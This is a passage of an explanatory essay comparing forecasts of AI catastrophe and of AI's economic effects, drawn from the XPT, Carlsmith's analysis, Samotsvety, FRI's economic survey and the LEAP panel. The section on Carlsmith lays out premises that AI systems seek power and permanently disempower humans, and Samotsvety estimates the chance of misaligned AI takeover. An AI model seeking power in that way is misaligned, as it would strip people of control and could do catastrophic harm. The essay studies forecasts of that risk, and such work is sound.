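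Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the switch from percentages to odds or the list of rare events mattered more. One argued that percentages bring to mind everyday chances between 5% and 95%, while odds bring to mind lotteries, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write 0.1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. Another thought the list had more influence, and suggested testing this by showing one group percentages with rare examples and another group odds with common ones.

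An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but it could still be very large. In a commenter's example, using odds lowers the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. Those factors would reduce the XPT's medians from 0.38% to 0.00038% for superforecasters and from 3% to 0.0003% for experts, making the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

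AI Impacts gives better reasons to think that its respondents did not mean tiny probabilities. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million, and felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many people also answered 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them had confused a large chance with a tiny one. Grace adds that if thinking about rare events sharply lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought more about AI should give lower figures, but they give slightly higher ones. This argument is weaker, because people who are already worried are more likely to have thought about the subject.

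The percentage format probably affects superforecasters even less. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, and one skeptic in the 2023 collaboration began at one in a billion, so the format did not stop them from giving very small numbers. A different format is therefore unlikely to change their estimates by several orders of magnitude, but it could plausibly change them by a factor of two or three, which would matter for any comparison with experts.

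A different audience can change the result as much as different wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey.

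In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI language models the original question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published surveys. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore get the impression of a consensus that does not exist among AI researchers.

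### Carlsmith's argument, stage by stage

A single percentage also doesn't show which part of the case for concern a person doubts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them. Hadshar lists the first four premises and Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% by 2070. The last row of the table shows what that estimate implies for the rest of the argument.

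| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
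| This grows until humans permanently lose power, and the loss is an existential catastrophe | about 37% | 5% |

Hadshar compares the combined probability of the first four premises, about 14%, with the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe from AI by 2100. This comparison overstates the disagreement, because an AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage without killing anyone, while the XPT's definition of catastrophe required more than a tenth of humanity to die.

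Small differences at each stage can produce a large difference in the final estimate. Suppose someone thinks each of the five probabilities in the table should be about 40% lower, at 39%, 48%, 24%, 39% and 22%. None of these figures would look like an extreme disagreement with Carlsmith, but their product is 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100.

The XPT's superforecasters did not give probabilities for these five premises, but in a survey after the tournament they estimated how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, how likely extinction was by 2100. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world just as profoundly. Their answers can be roughly compared with Carlsmith's in two stages.

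| | Carlsmith | XPT superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant kind of AI exists by 2070 | 65% | 13% | 5 |
| Disaster, if it does | 7.7% | 1% | 7.7 |
| Both | 5% | 0.13% | 38 |

On these figures, the superforecasters differ from Carlsmith about the arrival of advanced AI and somewhat more about what would follow. Differences in the questions inflate both ratios, because AI that can replace all human labour is a more demanding standard than an APS system, and extinction is a narrower outcome than an existential catastrophe. The 0.13% also leaves out any risk from AI short of AGI or from AGI that arrives after 2070.

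A comparison within the XPT avoids most of these problems, because superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions. Among those who took the later survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, or about nine times as high. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, and the ratio fell to six. Most of the disagreement therefore remained when both groups made the same assumption about timing.

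The size of the remaining gap depended on what respondents were told to assume and on the deadline for extinction. When the survey replaced AGI with a year in which world output grew by more than 15%, the superforecasters stayed at 1% and the experts gave 3%. With AGI by 2070 and the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered these questions, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

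The 2023 collaboration gives clearer evidence that skeptics mainly doubt the later premises. Its skeptics thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, so doubt about whether it would arrive this century cannot explain why they gave catastrophe a low probability.

Superforecasters' objections in the XPT and the collaboration apply to different premises of Carlsmith's argument. They expected researchers to learn to align AI, which counts against the third premise. Their trust in regulation and in governments' willingness to use force counts against the fourth and the last. Their point that an AI would struggle to kill people in remote places hardly affects the argument, because humans could permanently lose power while most of them were still alive. Superforecasters who relied heavily on that point might have given Carlsmith's outcome a noticeably higher probability than extinction.

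### Strong forecasters with higher estimates

Some forecasters with excellent records are much more worried than the XPT's superforecasters. Thirteen members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe happened before APS systems existed. That is about twelve times the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by the same year, and five times Carlsmith's 5%, although his estimate only went to 2070.

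Part of the twelvefold difference comes from differences between the questions. An AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, and Samotsvety's members did not have to allow for the chance that an earlier disaster would stop advanced AI from being built. They also expected advanced AI sooner. Grace and colleagues give the Samotsvety members' median year for artificial general intelligence as 2043, while the XPT superforecasters' median for a demanding list of AI capabilities was 2060.

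A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wrote that Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander had singled out Samotsvety and Metaculus, and more tentatively Wildeford, for their strong results in a 2023 forecasting contest. For Metaculus, Hadshar records 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, about twice the superforecasters' median, and 1.9% for extinction, about five times their median.

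The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, that members of the same community might influence one another, and that having similar views made the pattern easier to notice. The XPT had 88 superforecasters, so one persuasive member could not sway their median as easily as the median of a group of 13. Samotsvety's members may have spent longer on AI or known more about it, but that is a guess. Their estimate shows that people with a strong forecasting record can assign a high probability to disaster, so forecasting skill alone cannot explain the XPT superforecasters' low figures.

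## Economists, AI specialists and superforecasters on AI's economic effects

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration expected powerful AI this century but doubted that it would lead to catastrophe. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the same two questions for the economy: how fast AI will advance, and what would follow if it did. The FRI study collected forecasts for the United States in 2030 and 2050 from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Unlike the XPT and the collaboration, it treated economists as a separate group.

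### Who took part

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Economists needed a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist in a developed country, and either many citations or a post at a leading institution. The researchers found candidates through citation rankings, conference programmes and staff lists. After checks, 69 economists remained, of whom 43 studied growth and technology and 24 studied the economics of AI. The researchers also invited every living Nobel laureate in economics and several hundred other prominent economists, but only two of them took part.

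The AI specialists were 27 technical staff at companies that build or apply leading AI models and 25 AI policy researchers at American think tanks. Because almost half of them study AI policy and do not build AI, their answers are not directly comparable with those of the XPT's AI experts. FRI invited superforecasters it already knew and recruited the public through an online platform.

The survey took eight hours on average. Economists and AI specialists earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, with prizes for the best explanations but none for accuracy. Only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists contacted, about 3%, finished it, compared with 38 of 54 superforecasters.

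The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited. Of those who replied, 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the full list. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and to those in North America. The weighting left the main growth forecast unchanged but lowered economists' median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, from 58% to 55%.

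### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a solution to a hard problem | Partly autonomous laboratories improve existing technologies | Years of research take months or days |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
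| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels, with the contracts negotiated too |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it. For each scenario, respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would choose it most often as the best match.

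The slow scenario already looks dated in some respects. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem does not fit the scenario's assumption that AI rarely solves hard problems. But a panel in 2030 would also have to consider robots, and no scenario combines highly capable software with clumsy robots.

### Similar forecasts from all four groups

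The probabilities in the table are means, and the other figures are medians. Growth is the average annual change in the size of the economy after inflation. The labour force is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
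|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth, 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
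| Labour force, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Labour force, 2030, if progress is rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labour force, 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction. The groups forecasting AI's economic effects disagreed less. The largest gap between any two of them was between 3.5% and 5.3% growth in the late 2040s, and it appeared only in forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress.

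The economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth is higher than most official ones. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine others for 2025–2029. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, including those from the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and the International Monetary Fund. The ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. The American economy had grown by 2.4% a year over the previous five years, so the economists were mostly predicting that recent growth would continue, while official forecasters generally expected it to slow.

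Their 2.5% is also roughly what their answers for the separate scenarios imply. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

If events had since ruled out slow progress and the other two probabilities had risen in proportion, the result would be about 2.8%. Economists could therefore become much more optimistic about AI without changing their growth forecasts much.

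Small differences in growth add up over time, and the researchers calculate that rapid AI progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' main forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, notes that the country last had a decade of growth above 3.5% from 1992 to 2001. The labour force last fell below 60% of adults in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Economists expected large changes under rapid progress, but nothing close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

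Groups with similar forecasts still differed on policy. When asked about six proposals, 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, while 72% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers. In the earlier XPT, by contrast, groups that disagreed about the risk mostly agreed on where to spend extra money.

### Why economists expect moderate effects

In the rapid scenario, AI does most jobs better than people and costs no more. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth in that scenario must think something else holds the economy back. The respondents' written explanations suggest what that might be. The quotations here come from examples the researchers chose with help from a language model that scored explanations for quality, so they show how people reasoned but not how common each view was.

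Economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason. One recalled that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. This economist expected AI to spread faster, but thought companies would still need years to reorganise and satisfy regulators. Another wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first."

Economists expected people to adopt AI slowly. Generative AI assisted an estimated 3% of American work hours in 2024, and the median economist expected that share to reach 10% in 2030, or 24% if AI progress was rapid. With rapid progress, economists expected 62% by 2050, while superforecasters expected 33%.

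A second reason is that machines may replace people in some tasks but not others. If AI fully automates eight hours of a ten-hour job, a person must still do the other two, so each worker can finish at most five times as many jobs. Economists' forecasts of where people will work are consistent with this. Under rapid AI progress, they expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, while the AI specialists expected a rise to 50%.

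One economist thought that even under rapid progress, society would choose to keep people in politics, medicine and parts of teaching, but still expected few people to have conventional jobs by 2050, because machines could do almost everything else.

Other economists doubted that the benefits would show up in the growth figures. Companies that adopt AI spend money on training and new ways of working, which national accounts don't count as investment, so productivity can look poor at first and improve later. One respondent pointed out that many uses of chatbots are free, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could reduce the recorded value of health care. The same person expected inequality to limit demand, because the gains would go to people who already have more than they spend.

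Several also expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to partly offset AI's contribution. These factors could explain the modest growth in the main forecast, but they explain less well why rapid progress would add so little, since most would slow growth in all three scenarios.

The overall medians hide disagreement about how far AI can replace people. Fifteen economists forecast growth of at least 5% under rapid progress, and their median forecast for the labour force in 2050 was 47% of adults, against 58% for the other economists. The same split among superforecasters was wider, with medians of 30% and 59%. Those who forecast faster growth evidently expected machines to take over much of the work.

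### Separating disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy

People's growth forecasts may differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what better AI would do. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first was the main reason. To test this, Karger and colleagues divided the total variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into four parts.

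Let *Y* be growth, *R* whether AI progress is rapid, and *I* a forecaster picked at random. The researchers treated slow and moderate progress as a single alternative to rapid progress. With E for an average and Var for a variance, the formula is

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + Var(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

The first term is each person's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. The second is **disagreement about effects**, meaning disagreement between people about growth in the same scenario. The third is each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the fourth is **disagreement about speed**.

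An example from the paper's appendix has two forecasters with equal weight:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

A and B give rapid progress an average probability of 25%. A's probability is four times B's, so A's forecast gets four times the weight in the combined forecast for that scenario, which is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% for the alternative, which is 5.36 percentage points lower.

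The formula isolates disagreement about speed by applying these shared growth figures to each person's own probabilities. A's forecast becomes 2.24 + 0.4 × 5.36 = 4.38%, and B's becomes 2.24 + 0.1 × 5.36 = 2.78%. Each is 0.804 percentage points from the midpoint, so the variance is 0.804², or 0.65.

Disagreement about effects is measured by how far each person's growth forecasts are from the combined ones. The variance is 0.64 for rapid progress and 0.038 for the alternative, and weighting these by 25% and 75% gives 0.19. In this example, disagreement about speed is more than three times as large as disagreement about effects.

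The economists' real forecasts gave the opposite result.

| Share of total variance | Example | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about speed | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

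In economists' forecasts of growth for 2025–2029, disagreement about AI's economic effects was about 50 times as large as disagreement about the speed of AI progress. AI specialists and superforecasters showed the same pattern. Both kinds of disagreement were small compared with individuals' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

Economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The figure for speed is still tiny because economists expected rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth. The fourth term equals the variance of people's probabilities multiplied by the square of the growth gap between scenarios. The gap would have to be about seven times as wide for the two kinds of disagreement to contribute equally.

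Combining slow and moderate progress into one scenario also makes the formula count some disagreement about the pace of progress as disagreement about effects. Someone who expects slow progress will forecast lower growth for the combined scenario than someone who expects moderate progress. But the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, so by a rough calculation this accounts for one or two percentage points of the total variance. Disagreement about effects would still be several times larger than disagreement about the pace of progress.

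A more serious problem is that the dates don't match. The scenarios describe the end of 2030, but the first growth period stops at the beginning of that year, before AI has reached the abilities they describe. The second period starts 14 years after the scenarios. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different progress over those 14 years, and the formula also counts that difference as disagreement about AI's effects. One economist wrote that AI's state in 2030 would have "very little bearing" on its state in 2050.

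The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different AI abilities under the same label. They think this had little effect, because most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in software than in robots. This explanation is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. The survey is therefore fair evidence that economists disagree more about AI's economic effects over the next few years than about how fast AI will progress, but much weaker evidence for the middle of the century.

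### A superforecaster's objections

Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who had criticised the XPT, also took part in this survey and was shocked by how far the typical forecast was from his own. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) reports his February 2026 answers to nearly identical questions, because he had not kept his answers to this survey. He gave rapid progress a 49% chance and expected the American economy to grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, which would make it about 260 times as large.

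McCluskey accepts that he and the others may differ about 2030 mainly because they expect AI to spread at different speeds. For later decades, he rejects the distinction between ability and adoption. Economists' examples of slow adoption involve existing companies learning to use a new tool, but sufficiently capable AI could start and run new companies that put the old ones out of business and would not need to hire many people. He thinks AI that can do human work would make the economy larger in the same way as very fast population growth.

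A reader of FRI's summary argued that economists treat AI as a way to speed up existing work, but that fleets of robots could do without the buildings, shifts and managers that human workers need.

This argument is strong against the comparison with electricity, because electricity could not set up a factory by itself. It is weaker against the objection that energy, chips and construction capacity would be in short supply. McCluskey answers that the speed of building robots would become the main limit, and that manufacturing can grow much faster than 20% a year. Several economists had already objected in their explanations that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%.

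He also suspects that respondents relied too heavily on past growth rates. The paper, published the month before his post, had already raised this possibility because the screen where people entered their forecasts prominently displayed graphs of past data. Superforecasters in particular cited historical growth as the main reason for their forecasts.

McCluskey's last objection is that perhaps only the AI company staff who expected the least from AI were willing to take the time to reply. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to such staff, including some duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. They concede that the sample may have missed the most extreme views. However, AI specialists in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whom FRI recruited separately, gave a similar median for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, 6.0% compared with 5.3%.

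### No question about extinction

Karger and colleagues did not ask for the probability that AI would cause extinction, kill a large share of humanity or escape human control. Their closest question was a multiple-choice one about AI's effect on society by 2050, with answers ranging from a useful tool to a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution. The survey therefore provides no economists' figure to compare with the XPT's 0.38% and 3%.

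Respondents' beliefs about catastrophe could affect their forecasts only indirectly. They were told to enter −100% for growth if they believed human economic activity would have ceased. For the main questions, each person gave a median forecast, a low figure that they thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The low figure would be −100% only for someone who put the chance of such a collapse at 10% or more. Someone who put it at 3% could give almost the same three numbers as someone who put it at 0.38%.

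The median economist's low figure for growth in 2045–2049 was 0.4%. If respondents followed the instructions, at least half of the economists thought the chance of a complete economic collapse was no more than 10%. That limit is too high to distinguish the XPT's experts from its superforecasters.

A few respondents did enter −100%. One economist saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050 and entered 20% annual growth as the best case. A superforecaster thought artificial general intelligence was more likely than not by 2050 and gave humanity a 40% chance of going extinct if it arrived, which together imply an extinction risk of at least 20%. The same person expected such AI to increase growth enormously if people survived, so the same beliefs led to both a very high growth forecast and a very high estimate of extinction risk.

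A low growth forecast does not imply low risk either. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some economists listed existential risk, war and social collapse among the factors that could reduce growth if AI advanced rapidly. Participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about whether explosive growth would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

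## The monthly expert panel begun in 2025

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI asks the same people five or six questions about once a month. It repeats some of them later, so it can track how opinions change, unlike in the one-time survey of economic effects. Economists are one of the panel's four groups of experts. In May 2026, FRI asked the whole panel about an AI catastrophe, using the XPT's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years.

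### Recruitment, pay and scoring

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys. The panel began in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue it for at least three years. By the public launch that November, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

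FRI looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It invited the most cited authors on AI and on the economics of technology, contributors to leading AI models, technical staff at heavily funded AI companies, and researchers at AI policy think tanks. Invitees could also recommend others. About 7% of the 4,013 people on FRI's own lists took part, but only 3.5% of those from industry did.

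Of the people who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those FRI first invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of those who joined, compared with 18% of those first invited. Murphy and colleagues correct for these differences by giving some people's answers more weight, and report that the weights barely change the results.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, while members of the public get $8 per survey. Unlike the economic survey, LEAP also offers prizes for accuracy. FRI uses the Brier score for probabilities and the squared error for single-number estimates. Many questions ask instead for a median, a low figure that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. If *q* is one of these figures, *x* is the outcome, and τ is the stated chance of falling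 below *q* (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75), the penalty is

τ(*x* − *q*) if *x* is at least *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *x*) if it is lower.

If a forecaster's low figure is 20, they lose 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points when the outcome is 30 and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points when it is 10. On average, they lose the fewest points by giving a figure they think the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Both times are longer than the AI Impacts survey took, but experts still spent only seven to nine minutes per question.

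### Small differences between professions

Murphy and colleagues found little sign that economists doubt AI progress or that employees of AI companies expect too much of it, though both groups have that reputation. They took 68 forecasts, drawn from 14 questions, in which one direction clearly meant faster progress, and compared four professions on each. Of the 408 comparisons this gave (six pairs of professions for each forecast), only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

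Chance alone would produce about 20, fewer than the 32 observed. But the comparisons overlap heavily, because many use the same people's low, middle and high figures for the same question, so the excess is weak evidence that the professions differ at all.

Individual experts disagreed far more than the groups did. The four professions, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. But for 2030, a quarter of experts gave 10% or less and another quarter gave at least 50%. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. Since the professions' answers overlap so much, nearly all of this spread must come from disagreement within each profession.

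Superforecasters differed somewhat more from the experts. The two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, and where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The table gives median forecasts from the early surveys. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers the survey of November and December 2025.

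| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI helped discover, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Even chance that three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

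The experts and superforecasters differed by 12 percentage points on self-driving cars, one of the largest gaps between them. Answers varied more within each group, with the middle half ranging from 10% to 40% among experts and from 3% to 25% among superforecasters. The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about new drugs, so they do not simply distrust every large claim about AI.

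Murphy and colleagues also express these gaps as Cliff's delta. For two people picked at random, one from each group, delta is the chance that the first gives the higher forecast minus the chance that the second does. For self-driving cars in 2030, delta was 0.37, which means that, ignoring ties, the expert would give the higher figure in about 68 pairs in 100. The average across all 68 forecasts was only 0.098, or about 55 pairs in 100.

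Differences that small would be hard to detect between two professions. The second survey had 60 economists and 63 computer scientists, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For groups of that size, the standard error of delta is roughly

√[(60 + 63 + 1) / (3 × 60 × 63)] ≈ 0.105

so a gap must exceed about 0.2 to be significant. If economists and computer scientists really differed by 0.098, a single comparison would reveal it only about one time in six. However, if every pair of professions differed by that much, at least 16% of the 408 comparisons should have been significant, twice the share that Murphy and colleagues found. The typical gap between professions is therefore probably smaller than the modest one between experts and superforecasters.

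The 14 questions covered AI's abilities, adoption and impact. None of them asked about catastrophe.

### The mistake about rapid progress

FRI asked the panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario for AI progress as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When FRI launched the panel, it reported these figures as the average expert's probabilities for each scenario by 2030, which the question had not asked for.

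A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal worked out its consequences. Someone's forecast of the panel's vote depends both on how likely they think rapid progress is and on how well they expect the panel to recognise it. Two invented panellists illustrate how much that forecast can differ from the person's own probability of rapid progress.

| | Fay | Goran |
|---|---|---|
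| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 40% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 86% | 50% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it does not | 16% | 5% |
| Average expected share | 23% | 23% |

Under the squared-error rule that FRI uses for such questions, Fay should answer 0.1 × 86% + 0.9 × 16% = 23%, and Goran should answer 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. Their answers match even though Goran thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Fay does, so nobody can work out either person's probability of rapid progress from the answer alone.

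FRI corrected the white paper and its online summary, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel's verdict. He said researchers can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. He also argued that the mistake had little effect on the main findings, since each rests on several pieces of evidence. That is true of the comparison between professions, which used 14 questions.

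The corrected wording describes the question accurately, but readers cannot tell from it how respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster admitted giving their own probability of rapid progress, and others may have done the same, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions.

In the economic survey, which did ask for probabilities, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and AI specialists gave it 16%. These lower figures may reflect differences in the question, the respondents or both.

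### How forecasts had moved by spring 2026

FRI ran the panel's eighth survey (Wave 8) from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and published the results in June. The survey repeated a question from the first one about how much AI will have affected human society by 2040. Panellists divided their probabilities among the levels of a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is an event on the scale of the rise of humans.

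The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these results. The rows on AI's impact cover only people who answered both times.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level of impact, summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected level of impact, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Even chance that AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
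| Expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters' forecasts moved almost twice as far as experts' did, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. Superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the most likely level in 2025 and "technology of the century" by 2026. The share of experts who picked "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

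In this panel, the gap on extinction narrowed because the superforecasters raised their estimates faster than the experts did, whereas in the XPT it had narrowed because the experts lowered theirs. One possible reason for the increases is nine months of AI progress. Another is that FRI publishes each survey's results, so panellists could see how their forecasts compared with everyone else's. The two influences cannot be separated using these figures. Most individuals changed little, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rising by more than that and 11% falling by more than that.

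Part of the movement was towards the top of the scale. All the experts who took part in the spring gave average probabilities of 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave similar figures of 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The scale measures how large AI's effects will be, not whether they are good, so these figures are not estimates of danger. Level 10 might describe an AI that ended poverty and disease or one that killed everyone.

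The same survey covered AGI, defined this time as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. This wording avoids the earlier confusion because the answer is the probability of a definite event. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters.

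If the panel does agree this century, the median expert expects it to do so in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline uses the 2050 date, which assumes that the panel will agree this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it won't, the chance of agreement by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, in the late 2050s.

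Superforecasters now expect AGI and eight-hour software tasks slightly earlier than experts do. In the XPT, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did. The definitions and the people have changed since 2022, so the two sets of dates don't show how far anyone changed their forecasts. But slower expected progress can no longer explain superforecasters' caution as a group, at least on these two questions.

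### Catastrophe and smaller disasters

The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, turned to risk. Panellists gave the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe if progress by 2030 was slow, and again if it was rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' medians:

| AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
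|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
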